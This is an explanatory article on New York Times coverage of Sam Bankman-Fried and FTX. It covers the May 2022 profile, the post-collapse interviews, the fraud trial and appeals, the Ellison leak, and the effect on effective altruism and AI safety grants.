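# New York Times coverage of Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX and effective altruism

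## FTX, its founder and the first Times reports on both

FTX was an online exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin. Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded it in 2019 and ran it until 11 November 2022, when it filed for bankruptcy about $8 billion short of what it owed its customers. He was also the best-known donor in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. David Yaffe-Bellany profiled him for The New York Times in May 2022, in *A Crypto Emperor's Vision*. Three days after the bankruptcy filing, the same reporter published an interview with him, *How Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto empire collapsed*. Much of the later dispute over the newspaper's coverage goes back to these two articles.

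### Two companies and one pool of money

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* (2022), filed against Bankman-Fried that December, describes how his companies were connected. He and the programmer Gary Wang founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, in October 2017. Bankman-Fried owned 90% of it and Wang the rest. Alameda began with arbitrage, buying a currency where it was cheap and selling it where it was expensive. FTX opened in May 2019, with the engineer Nishad Singh as a third founder, and Alameda became its main market maker, standing ready to buy and sell so that other customers could trade. Bankman-Fried therefore controlled both a marketplace and a large trader on it.

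Customers' money reached Alameda in two ways, the first of which was through banks. People who wanted to put dollars into FTX sent them to accounts that Alameda controlled, some in the name of a subsidiary, North Dimension, whose website did not disclose any link to Alameda. Alameda mixed these deposits with its own funds, a practice known as commingling, and spent them. FTX's database recorded the debt under an internal label, "fiat@ftx.com", without linking it to Alameda. By 2022 Alameda's share of that debt exceeded $8 billion.

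FTX's software gave Alameda a second way to draw on other customers' deposits. From August 2019, the exchange's code let Alameda's account fall below zero, which no other customer's account could do, and Bankman-Fried had the limit raised, eventually to tens of billions of dollars. In May 2020 he also exempted Alameda from automatic liquidation, in which FTX sold a borrower's holdings when the collateral behind a loan shrank too far. The CFTC (2022), the US regulator of futures markets, described the same "essentially unlimited line of credit". These were allegations when the regulators filed them, but a federal court has since convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and sentenced him to 25 years in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*).

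When cryptocurrency prices fell in May 2022, Alameda's lenders wanted their loans back. According to the SEC, Alameda could not repay them, and Bankman-Fried directed FTX to send Alameda billions of dollars more in customer assets. Outsiders did not learn of this for another six months.

On 2 November the trade publication CoinDesk reported on Alameda's balance sheet, which seemed to show that the firm relied too heavily on FTT, a token issued by FTX itself (Fortune, 2024). FTT held its price only while people trusted FTX, so Alameda's reserves would lose value just when it needed them. According to a later account in the online magazine Tablet, a newsletter called Dirty Bubble Media then questioned whether FTX was solvent. Changpeng Zhao, who ran the rival exchange Binance, held about $580 million of FTT, and on 6 November he announced on Twitter that he was selling it. FTX's customers rushed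 to withdraw their money. Zhao agreed to buy FTX but had backed out by 9 November. On 11 November FTX and Alameda filed for bankruptcy.

An exchange that keeps its customers' deposits can survive a rush of withdrawals because it can return all the money. A bank often can't, because it lends deposits out, legally and with its customers' knowledge. FTX had told its customers that it kept their money separate from its own. This difference matters to the later argument over the phrase "run on deposits".

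### The ideas behind the donations

Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) traces effective altruism to the philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" applied utilitarian reasoning to world hunger. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, both at Oxford, later shaped the movement. One of its ideas is earning to give, which means choosing a highly paid career to donate much of the income. MacAskill made the case for it to Bankman-Fried in person when Bankman-Fried was a student. According to a retelling quoted by a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill argued that someone who wants to do as much good as possible can often do it by making as much money as possible and giving it all away.

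Many effective altruists are longtermists, who believe that improving the far future is a key moral priority and often try to do so by reducing risks of human extinction. One cause they favour is AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. The FTX Future Fund, the longtermist grantmaking arm of Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation, launched in February 2022, and its whole team resigned that November.

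### The profile of May 2022

Yaffe-Bellany, who covered cryptocurrency for the Times, built the profile around a conference that FTX held in the Bahamas in late April 2022. Bankman-Fried, wearing shorts, performed a comedy routine there with Anthony Scaramucci, the former White House communications director, and shared a stage with Tony Blair and Bill Clinton. Forbes estimated Bankman-Fried's fortune at $21.2 billion at the time.

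The profile used moral philosophy to explain how Bankman-Fried did business. Before making a decision, he asked colleagues for its expected value, attaching numbers to the possible outcomes and looking for a positive total. Yaffe-Bellany traced this habit to Bankman-Fried's parents, two Stanford law professors who had both studied utilitarianism, the theory that the right decision is the one that brings the greatest happiness to the greatest number. His father recalled that the family discussed such things at home. The profile called Bankman-Fried an "admirer of Peter Singer", described his lunch with MacAskill, and reported that he gave away half his salary while working at the trading firm Jane Street. He had given $50 million the year before to pandemic work and AI research (the profile's only mention of AI), and he planned to give up to $1 billion in 2022. He gave a longtermist reason,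 saying that trillions of people have yet to be born and that the lasting effect on the world matters most.

Ari Paul, in *While Crypto Bro scammed clients, reporters scammed readers*, a critique for the media watchdog FAIR, ranked the article among the "silliest suck-ups" in the press and quoted the lines on utilitarianism and Singer as proof. Those lines are weak evidence, because they report what Bankman-Fried believed and where he got it, and the same article included Singer's disagreement. Singer praised the giving in general, but said he had urged Bankman-Fried towards charities for people in extreme poverty and was not sure he had persuaded him. This is a real dispute within effective altruism, and a general reader would have found it in the article in May 2022.

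Tablet's writer, Ashley Rindsberg, went further and called the profile the culmination of a "drumbeat" of flattering Times coverage. Some of this criticism is fair. Yaffe-Bellany did write that the billionaire lived modestly, which Rindsberg contrasted with the $40 million penthouse. But Rindsberg also wrote that the football player Tom Brady approached Bankman-Fried at a party, a story that the profile tells about the actor Orlando Bloom, and didn't mention the scrutiny, though there was a fair amount of it.

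Most of the article concerned Washington. Bankman-Fried wanted the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a smaller and more lenient regulator than the SEC, to let FTX offer Americans bets with borrowed money. Yaffe-Bellany reported that 80% of FTX's $1.1 billion in revenue came from products that were illegal in the United States. He quoted Lee Reiners, a former Federal Reserve official teaching at Duke, who thought ordinary people should not trade such products at all. He also reported the complaint that Bankman-Fried's political spending served his business. That spending included $5.6 million for Joe Biden's presidential campaign and more than $10 million that a political committee he funded had spent on Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate in Oregon. One of Flynn's opponents complained of a tax-dodging billionaire in the Bahamas. Yaffe-Bellany also noticed that Bankman-Fried's scruffiness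 was an act. When a colleague told him to cut his hair, he replied that a haircut would have negative expected value, because people needed to think he looked crazy.

The profile was sceptical about Bankman-Fried's lobbying and the way he dressed, but it was trusting about his company. Yaffe-Bellany wrote that Bankman-Fried had passed control of Alameda to long-time colleagues and turned to building the exchange. According to the SEC, he remained Alameda's chief executive until October 2021 and kept making its main decisions after that. No outsider could have found the hidden line of credit by asking, and investors who put $1.8 billion into FTX did not find it either. But the profile also did not address the conflict of interest, although a man who owns both an exchange and a large trader on it has an obvious reason to favour the trader. By Yaffe-Bellany's later account, critics had raised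 this and Bankman-Fried had defended the arrangement.

### The interview of 14 November

Yaffe-Bellany spoke to Bankman-Fried on Sunday 13 November until past midnight. At the start of the article, he writes that Bankman-Fried "sounded surprisingly calm" and said he was getting some sleep.

Bankman-Fried conceded mostly management mistakes. He said that he had expanded too fast, that his investments in other companies had not been worth the attention they took, and that attacking Zhao in private meetings in Washington was "not a good strategic move". He also said that Alameda had built up a "margin position" on FTX worth billions of dollars, which was "substantially larger than I had thought it was", and that he would have caught the risk if he had concentrated more. He would not say how large the position was or where he was, and he would not discuss the prospect of prison.

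Yaffe-Bellany's other sources included nine of Bankman-Fried's colleagues and business partners, as well as internal messages. Bankman-Fried had kept information from key staff during that year's buying spree and had resisted advice to hire more people. None of the venture capital firms that backed FTX had a seat on its board. Alameda was supposed to work from separate offices, but a recent visitor had seen its chief executive, Caroline Ellison, sitting within view of screens showing FTX's trading data.

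The article's most serious passage, which comes late, describes a meeting Ellison held with Alameda's staff on Wednesday 9 November. According to a person familiar with the meeting, she said Alameda had borrowed money and spent it on venture investments, then used FTX customers' funds to repay the lenders when they called in their loans that spring. She said Singh, Wang and Bankman-Fried also knew. The Wall Street Journal had reported the meeting first, as the article acknowledged. Yaffe-Bellany added, citing a person familiar with FTX's finances, that the exchange had lent Alameda as much as $10 billion.

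Ellison's account, in which Bankman-Fried knew in the spring that customers' money was paying Alameda's debts, conflicts with his own account that he overlooked a risk because he was busy. More than twenty-five paragraphs separate the two versions, and Yaffe-Bellany never pointed out the conflict. Bankman-Fried's assurance that he was "working constructively with regulators" comes directly after the passage on the $10 billion. According to the newsletter writer Molly White, the judge at his trial later found that he had committed perjury in claiming not to have known until the autumn of 2022 that Alameda had spent customers' deposits.

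### The "puff piece" dispute

The reaction was immediate and mostly furious. The trade site BeInCrypto collected some of it. Brian Armstrong, who ran the exchange Coinbase, accused the Times of "writing puff pieces on a criminal", and the whistleblower Edward Snowden used the same phrase. Jesse Powell of the exchange Kraken accused the paper of promoting "the FTX scam" while defaming more reliable firms. Armstrong and Powell competed with FTX, and Powell was plainly acting on an older grievance against the paper.

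Matt Novak, writing for the technology site Gizmodo, criticized the article in the most detail. He wrote that the interview showed Bankman-Fried through a "gauzy lens", as if a reporter had talked to the swindler Bernie Madoff and concluded that he had made some bad investments. Going through the article quotation by quotation, Novak argued that "borrowed" was the wrong word for money that FTX had no right to lend, and that FTT was a speculative asset FTX had made up and then counted as wealth, not a token "invented to facilitate trading". The article also left out a reported theft of about $600 million from FTX over the weekend.

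Rindsberg complained in Tablet that the article's language was passive and soft. He cited a widely shared tweet by the business writer Trung Phan, who had searched the article for "fraud", "crime", "stolen", "theft", "criminal" and "hidden" and found none of them.

Phan was right that none of the six words is in the text, but their absence proves less than it seems to. Nobody had charged Bankman-Fried with anything by 14 November, and a newspaper that calls an uncharged man a thief takes a legal risk that people on Twitter seldom consider. The article did raise the question of whether FTX had "improperly used billions of dollars of customer funds", and it reported that federal prosecutors were contacting possible witnesses. It also included Ellison's statement, which describes the misuse of customers' money without any of Phan's words. Neither Novak nor Rindsberg mentioned that statement,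 though it is the most damaging part of the article.

Pixel Envy's *New York Times Runs Bizarre Softball Article on FTX's Sam Bankman-Fried* acknowledged that a man in legal jeopardy might have given no real answers, but faulted Yaffe-Bellany for not showing how Bankman-Fried dodged. This complaint is also somewhat overstated, because Yaffe-Bellany wrote four times that Bankman-Fried had "declined" to say something, and the summary under the headline said that he "shared few details" about customers' funds. The blog's criticism of the ending was stronger. The article closes with Bankman-Fried's puzzling one-letter tweets, which it treats as a whim. Twitter users had a better explanation, which was that posting a new tweet while deleting an old one could fool the accounts that track deletions. Bankman-Fried had deleted more than a hundred tweets.

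The stronger objections are that the article left out facts other reporters had already published, most of which Novak listed. Reuters had reported that at least $4 billion of FTX's funds, including customers' deposits, had gone to prop up Alameda. The Financial Times had found that FTX held only $900 million in assets it could readily sell. Its largest holding was $2.2 billion of a token called Serum, which FTX and Alameda had created, and all the Serum on the market was worth $88 million. From these figures, readers could have seen that customers' withdrawals exposed a shortfall that already existed. Without them, the article's statement that "a run on deposits left his crypto exchange, FTX, with an $8 billion shortfall" reverses cause and effect. The article also omitted what FTX had told customers about the safety of their money. Those statements made the loan to Alameda a possible crime.

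It is hard to measure how much this mattered to readers, but one early case is suggestive. That same evening, Verne Kopytoff (2022) wrote up the interview in *Sam Bankman-Fried realizes that his Twitter war with rival CZ...* for Fortune. The story led with Bankman-Fried's regret about Zhao, then covered his sleep and video games. It gave Bankman-Fried's version and did not mention Alameda or Ellison's account.

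CoinDesk, whose reporting had started the collapse, published a column that was kinder to the Times than its headline suggested. *Let's Talk About the New York Times' 'Puff Piece' on Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022) called the article "fine", given how much was still speculation and how little room a writer on deadline has. But it said the interview was probably a missed opportunity. Bankman-Fried had stayed on the line for over an hour, yet the article did not quote him directly confirming or denying that he had illegally mixed the two companies' funds. He might never have given such a quotation, but he was willing to talk. Within days he was exchanging direct messages with Kelsey Piper of Vox. According to *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, their conversation covered FTX and Alameda in depth and showed he had lied in earlier interviews for the sake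 of his image.

Neither Yaffe-Bellany nor the Times appears to have answered the critics publicly. When the reporter appeared that week on The Daily, the paper's podcast, the Times promoted the interview and again conceded that he had shared few details.

Criticism of the Times had hardened by the end of November. Robert Kuttner (2022), co-editor of the magazine The American Prospect, argued on 28 November that the coverage had got worse since the interview. A later Times article on FTX and Alameda explained that "trouble in one unit shook up the other", which hid the fact that Bankman-Fried had been trading with customers' money and losing it. Another, by Yaffe-Bellany, questioned the effectiveness of Gary Gensler, the SEC's chairman, and quoted a Republican congressman, Tom Emmer, against him, without mentioning that the campaign organisation Emmer led had benefited from $2.75 million in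 donations from an FTX executive and the company's political committee. This charge is better founded than the one about missing words, because the donations bore directly on how far to trust Emmer. Kuttner blamed Yaffe-Bellany by name and asked where the editors had been. On 30 November CoinDesk ran a column by David Z. Morris (2022), *FTX's Collapse Was a Crime, Not an Accident*, which called Bankman-Fried a con man and told readers they might not learn this from the Times.

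Some journalists thought the failure went well beyond one newspaper. Jessica Lessin, who runs the technology news site The Information, wrote that reporters and editors, Lessin included, had been so busy mocking what cryptocurrency could not do, such as buy a coffee, that they ignored the vast financial system already built around it, mostly for trading the coins themselves, and that few had examined its risks. Jeff John Roberts (2023), in *Crypto Twitter, mainstream media, and who really exposed FTX*, defended journalists against a different claim, that social media influencers had outdone them. Roberts pointed out that CoinDesk worked like a conventional newsroom under a Wall Street Journal veteran, and that the Journal and Bloomberg had done much to expose Bankman-Fried. Most of that exposure came after the collapse had begun, so it does little to answer Lessin's criticism.

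Lessin's diagnosis only partly fits the Times. Yaffe-Bellany had looked at the trading system in May and quoted people who thought it was dangerous. But he described the danger as customers losing their money on bad bets, and did not ask who was holding that money in the meantime.

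## The DealBook Summit interview and the leak of Caroline Ellison's writings

In its column on the 14 November interview, CoinDesk complained that the Times had not quoted Bankman-Fried directly on whether he had mixed FTX's money with Alameda's. On 30 November 2022, the Times columnist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed him for more than an hour at the DealBook Summit, the business conference that Sorkin hosts for the paper each year. Sorkin asked repeatedly whether he had improperly taken customers' deposits and lent them to Alameda. Bankman-Fried replied that he "didn't knowingly commingle funds".

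According to HPPR's *Sam Bankman-Fried strikes apologetic pose* (2022), an NPR story, Bankman-Fried had agreed to take part before FTX collapsed, and many people wondered whether he would still show up. He appeared by video from the Bahamas, where regulators were investigating him, and CNBC and the Times website broadcast the conversation. When Sorkin asked whether his lawyers thought it was a good idea to speak, Bankman-Fried said, "No, they're very much not," and added that he had a duty to explain what had happened.

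### What Bankman-Fried told Sorkin

Sorkin read out messages from FTX customers who said they had lost their life savings. Bankman-Fried apologised and said that he "didn't try to commit fraud on anyone". CoinDesk's *Former FTX CEO Sam Bankman-Fried* reported that he attributed the missing money to an accounting mistake. He said there had been a "substantial discrepancy" between the company's audited accounts and the figures on its internal dashboards, and that the size of Alameda's debt had surprised him. He also said that he had not been running Alameda.

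When Sorkin pressed him on how close FTX and Alameda were, Bankman-Fried replied that Alameda had accounted for about 45% of trading on FTX in 2019 and only about 2% in 2022. This didn't answer the question, because a firm can trade little on an exchange and still owe it billions. He saw nothing inappropriate in employees of the two companies living together.

He began his account of the final week with Changpeng Zhao's tweet of 6 November, which he said had started a "run on the bank" of about $4 billion a day. He said he had felt "quite good" on 5 November about FTX's ability to pay its customers and "quite uneasy" by 7 November. Asked about criminal liability, he said that he was not focusing on it and that there would be a time to think about his own future. When he said "I've had a bad month," the audience laughed.

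News reports on the interview hardly mentioned effective altruism. HPPR and CoinDesk covered only the money and what Bankman-Fried had known, and neither mentioned the movement or his donations.

### His claims at the trial

The criminal trial opened in Manhattan in October 2023, before Judge Lewis Kaplan. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh had pleaded guilty, and all three testified against Bankman-Fried. Ellison and Singh testified under cooperation agreements, which gave them a reason to please the prosecution. Their testimony still deserves considerable weight, because the three knew different parts of the business and their accounts were consistent.

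Wang, who knew the code, testified that Bankman-Fried had ordered Alameda's special credit line and that it was $65 billion, Courthouse News reported. Ellison testified that Alameda had obtained about $14 billion of customers' assets and later repaid some of it, according to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Caroline Ellison Testimony & Transcripts*. She said Alameda had used the assets for trading, investments, political donations, loans to insiders and repayments to lenders.

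In the DealBook interview, Bankman-Fried had denied only that he "knowingly" commingled funds, so none of this would contradict his answer if he had been unaware of it. In June 2022, when lenders wanted to see Alameda's finances, Ellison prepared alternative versions of its balance sheet. She testified that Bankman-Fried chose one that concealed roughly $10 billion borrowed from FTX's customers. If that is true, he knew about the borrowing five months before he told Sorkin that it had surprised him.

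The accounting story was partly true, since FTX's software did have a bug that distorted the record of what Alameda owed. But the programmer Adam Yedidia testified that Alameda still owed customers about $8 billion after the bug was fixed, according to the archive's summary of the third day. The bug explains some of the confusion about the figure, but not the debt itself.

Bankman-Fried's claim that he did not run Alameda was partly true. Ellison managed much of its daily business, and the defence questioned her at length about her authority there. But she testified that he kept the power to make major decisions and directed important investments and repayments.

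The trial evidence most undermined Bankman-Fried's account of the last week. He told Sorkin that he was uneasy by 7 November, the day he tweeted that FTX and its assets were fine. Singh, who had learned in September that Alameda was borrowing $13 billion from FTX, told the jury that he had objected to the public assurances Bankman-Fried proposed during the crisis. According to the archive's *Nishad Singh Testimony & Transcripts*, Singh said the claims that FTX was fine and could cover its customers' holdings were false.

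Can Sun, FTX's general counsel, saw a spreadsheet that same day showing that the exchange was $7 billion short of what it needed to meet withdrawals. The archive's *Can Sun Testimony & Transcripts* says Bankman-Fried asked him for possible legal justifications. Sun considered several, including that customers had lent their assets voluntarily, and found that none fitted the facts as he understood them. He resigned the next day.

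Bankman-Fried remembered a friendlier conversation. He testified that Sun had sorted customers' assets into categories, some of which Alameda could borrow, such as those lent out to earn interest. But even in this version, Sun was not sure that FTX's terms of service allowed anyone to borrow assets that customers were simply holding on the exchange, which were the deposits most people meant when they asked where their money was.

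Bankman-Fried told the jury much the same thing he had told Sorkin. He said he had made mistakes in managing risk but had not committed fraud, and that an $8 billion balance had surprised him. When the prosecutor Danielle Sassoon asked during cross-examination whether he denied that Alameda could withdraw billions of dollars on its line of credit without facing automatic liquidation, he said, "I don't deny it, no."

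On 2 November 2023 the jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts, two of fraud and five of conspiracy. Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years on 28 March 2024 and said that Bankman-Fried had known he was doing wrong and had made "a very bad bet" about his chances of getting away with it.

### The appeals

Bankman-Fried based his appeal on a version of what he had said at the DealBook Summit. He argued that FTX had been solvent all along and had failed only because too many customers wanted their money at once. His lawyers said that Kaplan had wrongly stopped him from presenting evidence that he believed the exchange could cover withdrawals.

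The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit unanimously rejected this on 12 June 2026. Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026) quotes Judge Barrington Parker's opinion, which called the prosecution's evidence "conservatively stated, robust" and said Bankman-Fried had used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank". On the main legal point, Parker wrote that customers "were defrauded as soon as Bankman-Fried transferred their money to Alameda", however strongly he believed he might return it.

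In *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*, Molly White traces that rule to *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that a person who uses an important lie to get someone's money commits fraud even without intending to leave the victim poorer. Some of FTX's investments, above all its stake in the AI company Anthropic, did very well after the bankruptcy and helped to repay customers. The Second Circuit called this "irrelevant" to whether Bankman-Fried had committed fraud. The ruling also settles much of the earlier argument about the phrase "run on deposits", because the run explains when FTX failed but began after the crime was complete.

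The court treated his lawyers' advice similarly. Bankman-Fried wanted to tell the jury that FTX's attorneys were involved in some of the transactions. Kaplan first made him testify about this without the jury present, and he had either not told the lawyers the full story or could not recall doing so. The appeals court agreed that mentioning the lawyers would have given his conduct a "misplaced air of legality".

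It also upheld an order to forfeit $11 billion. On 28 April, Kaplan had separately turned down a motion for a new trial that Bankman-Fried wrote himself. Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026) reports that Bankman-Fried had tried to withdraw the motion, saying the judge would not be fair.

Bankman-Fried petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 September 2026. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, he asked whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in a case like his, and whether the forfeiture is an unconstitutional "crushing fine". The first question is reasonable. If customers' losses have no bearing on whether he committed the crime, it is not obvious why jurors should hear about them, particularly when he could not argue that FTX was able to repay those customers. But the Supreme Court takes very few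 cases, and White had already rated his chances as slim. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* reported that the government's response was due on 16 November. Bankman-Fried has also applied for a presidential pardon.

### Should the Times have given him a stage?

None of this testimony existed in November 2022, so viewers had to judge Bankman-Fried by his manner and his answers, and they disagreed sharply. Bill Ackman, a well-known hedge fund manager, tweeted, "Call me crazy, but I think @sbf is telling the truth." Roberts (2022) took the opposite view in Fortune the next morning, in *Sam Bankman-Fried's big interview was a train wreck*, adding that it was one "even by crypto standards". Effective altruists had a particular reason to doubt him, because the post on their own forum about his messages to Kelsey Piper had already warned that he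 lied to interviewers.

Critics objected that the interview served Bankman-Fried. He followed it with *Good Morning America* and a series of other appearances, and Axios' *The SBF media blitz's key messages* (2022) observed that he repeated certain messages across them. Axios wrote that the appearances revealed very little that reporters had not already uncovered, so the coverage might be serving his purposes as much as the public's. CoinDesk's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Self-Incrimination Tour* (2022) argued that the tour might sway "the underinformed" but could only hurt him in court.

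Ackman's tweet suggests that the first half of that prediction was too optimistic. Ackman invests for a living and was not underinformed about finance. One tweet can't show how many other people believed Bankman-Fried, but it does show that he could persuade someone who should have been skeptical by sounding calm and apologetic for an hour.

Bankman-Fried left prosecutors few written records because he had set most of FTX's internal chats to delete automatically. At the trial he traced this habit to Jane Street, where junior traders learned a "New York Times Test", the idea that anything they wrote down might end up on the paper's front page. Kessler (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried's Post-Collapse Media Blitz Has Clearly Backfired*, noted that he applied the test oddly by deleting his messages and then telling his story to the Times in person.

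When Bankman-Fried said under cross-examination that he did not recall making a statement, Sassoon would produce the quotation from one of several interviews, including Sorkin's. At one point she played a recording and asked whether the voice was his. "It sounds like it," he said, according to Schwartz (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried's infamous media tour backfires*.

But Bankman-Fried made the most useful admission to a different journalist, Zeke Faux of Bloomberg. Faux had visited him in the Bahamas and asked whether Alameda had to follow the same margin rules as other traders. Bankman-Fried conceded that it did not, and that "there was more leeway". In court he would not accept that Alameda had been exempt from the rules, so Sassoon showed him Faux's article.

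The difference probably lies in the questions. Faux asked how the exchange worked, and an answer to that is either true or false. Sorkin mainly asked whether Bankman-Fried had done something improper, which let him deny doing so "knowingly" and shift the question from money to his state of mind. Three of his former colleagues later disproved this denial in testimony under oath.

The argument that the interview put testable statements on record is sound, but they weren't tested in front of a jury for eleven months. Until then, the public had Bankman-Fried's account and whatever Sorkin had managed to say against it. The Times could have partly made up for this by printing what was already known beside each answer. Cancelling the interview would still have been worse, because Bankman-Fried was talking to almost anyone who asked, and Sorkin at least put the accusation of misusing deposits to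 him several times.

### Ellison's private writings

Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried on 12 December 2022, less than two weeks after the interview. Once he was in the United States, a judge released him on a $250 million bond to his parents' house in Palo Alto, California, where he kept talking to reporters.

On 20 July 2023 the Times published *Inside the Private Writings of Caroline Ellison, Star Witness in the FTX Case*, by Yaffe-Bellany and Matthew Goldstein. It drew on personal documents Ellison wrote before FTX collapsed. In them she described feeling unhappy and overwhelmed at work, doubted she was suited to running Alameda, and wrote about her break-up with Bankman-Fried. Ellison had already pleaded guilty, and Bankman-Fried's trial was less than three months away.

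Prosecutors wrote to Kaplan the same day. Bankman-Fried's lawyers had confirmed that he had met one of the reporters in person and shared documents with him. The prosecutors argued that Bankman-Fried was trying to discredit a witness and influence potential jurors, and they asked for an order limiting what people involved in the case could say outside court. At a hearing on 26 July, they asked the judge to jail him. Kaplan imposed a temporary gag order while he considered the request. In a later filing, the prosecutors said there had been more than 100 phone calls between Bankman-Fried and one of the article's authors.

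The defence replied that the reporter had already been working on the story and had other sources, and that a defendant whose reputation was under attack had the right to speak to the press. In early August, the Times's lawyer, David McCraw, wrote to the court to object to a broad gag order and defend the article. He argued that Ellison had confessed to a central role in an enormous fraud, and that it was natural for the public to want to know who she was and for newspapers to tell them.

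This is a convincing defence of reporting on Ellison, because her doubts about her own competence bore on how Alameda was run and her guilty plea had made her a public figure in the case. It is less convincing about how the paper got the material. Readers see a witness's private unhappiness quite differently once they know that the man she is about to testify against supplied the evidence of it, and the prosecutors' letter made his role public.

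Kaplan revoked bail on 11 August, finding probable cause to believe that Bankman-Fried had tried to tamper with witnesses at least twice. One attempt was a message in January 2023 to the general counsel of FTX's American business, suggesting that they "vet things with each other", and the other was the leak of Ellison's writings. Kaplan reasoned that a former partner would be unlikely to share such intimate writings except to hurt, discredit and frighten their author, and that the constitutional right to free speech does not cover speech meant to intimidate a witness.

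Probable cause is a far lower standard than the proof needed for a conviction, and prosecutors never charged Bankman-Fried with tampering. Kaplan's finding concerned his motive for sharing the documents, not whether the Times was right to print them. An appeals panel upheld his detention in September, so he prepared for trial in a Brooklyn jail. Ellison took the stand on 10 October and testified over three days.

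## The Times reports on effective altruism and AI safety money

Kulish (2022), in *FTX's collapse casts a pall on a philanthropy movement*, reported in the Times within days of the bankruptcy filing that the entire board of Bankman-Fried's charity, the FTX Foundation, had consisted of Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, who all later testified against him. The article, which Khaleej Times reprinted, ran in print on 14 November, the date of Yaffe-Bellany's interview, and has held up much better than the interview.

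Kulish described charities hurrying to replace money Bankman-Fried had promised them, and effective altruists wondering whether they had helped improve his reputation. William MacAskill had already raised that possibility on Twitter, writing that some of FTX's goodwill came from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting, and that "if that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." MacAskill did not answer the paper's request for comment.

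The article also returned to the lunch where MacAskill introduced Bankman-Fried, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to earning to give. Bankman-Fried arrived wanting to work on animal welfare.

Bankman-Fried had spoken to the Times about effective altruism in October 2022, a month before FTX failed. He said he would give away the vast majority of his fortune within 10 to 20 years. Asked whether he had set up an endowment, he said he was paying as he went because he was "not liquid enough" for an endowment to make sense. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) treated this remark as a missed warning.

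That is mostly hindsight. Any founder whose wealth consists of shares in his own company could say the same thing, and the remark revealed nothing about customers' deposits. But it mattered to the people he funded because, without an endowment, every instalment he had promised depended on FTX staying in business. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, was still waiting for two-thirds of a $5 million grant for reporting on pandemics and biological threats when FTX collapsed.

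### Grants to the grantmakers' own organisations

Kulish's most important findings concerned the FTX Future Fund, the foundation's longtermist arm. Its largest listed grant, $15 million, went to Longview, which named MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, the fund's head, among its advisers. The second largest, $13.9 million, went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill had helped to found and where both men were trustees. MacAskill also advised the Future Fund, so each man had ties to the fund and to both recipients.

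Kulish also wrote that a significant share of the grants went to building the movement, and the Future Fund's own figures support this. By the middle of 2022 it had put $34 million of its $132 million into effective altruism as a cause, more than into any other area. Longview is a weaker example of movement building, since it planned to pass its money on to work such as nuclear weapons policy, but the conflict of interest remains. The fund screened for such conflicts in grants that its outside advisers recommended, while the Longview grant came from the fund's own staff.

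Kahn (2022) reported the same overlaps in Fortune on the evening of 14 November, in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*. Neither Kulish nor Kahn alleged that MacAskill or Beckstead had profited personally. The charge is that nobody independent was in a position to object, and it applies more strongly to the foundation's board, whose three directors all worked for Bankman-Fried. An outside director might not have discovered the fraud, but would have had a reason to ask where the donations came from.

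The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy filing, according to Reynolds (2022) in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses paying for their work. The five signatories, who included MacAskill, expected that the fund would be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to.

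### How much the Future Fund gave

The published totals are confusing because the latest figure for the Future Fund is the lowest. Kulish reported $90 million, Kahn reported $160 million, and PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding* reported $132 million. The Associated Press reported $190 million, but for a larger group of charities.

| Total | Date | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
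| $132 million | Mid-2022 | 262 Future Fund grants and investments | PYMNTS |
| $160 million | 1 September 2022 | Grants the Future Fund said it had awarded | Kahn |
| $90 million | October 2022 | The Future Fund's part of $140 million that the FTX Foundation said it had given away | Kulish |
| $190 million | November 2022 | Donations by the foundation and related nonprofits | AP |

The figures of $132 million and $160 million fit a running total of awards that grew over the summer. The $90 million can't belong to the same series, because a running total doesn't fall. The most likely explanation is that it counts money the fund had paid, since many grants came in instalments. If so, about $70 million in promised grants was still unpaid when FTX failed. The $90 million might also leave out investments. Kulish was careful to write that it was unclear how much of the money had reached recipients.

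The choice of figure affects how one judges the fund. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) set a goal, at the fund's launch in February 2022, of distributing at least $100 million that year. The fund had passed this goal by the summer if awards are counted, but according to the October figure it never reached it.

The gap fell hardest on individuals. PYMNTS reported that some researchers who had been counting on the fund had to abandon their PhDs.

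### The $530 million for AI

Kulish had mentioned AI only in a list of causes that ranged from pandemics to settling distant planets. In December 2022 the Times devoted an article to AI, *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I.* According to the summary under the headline, more than $530 million had gone into fighting the dangers that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues saw in AI, and those efforts were now "reeling".

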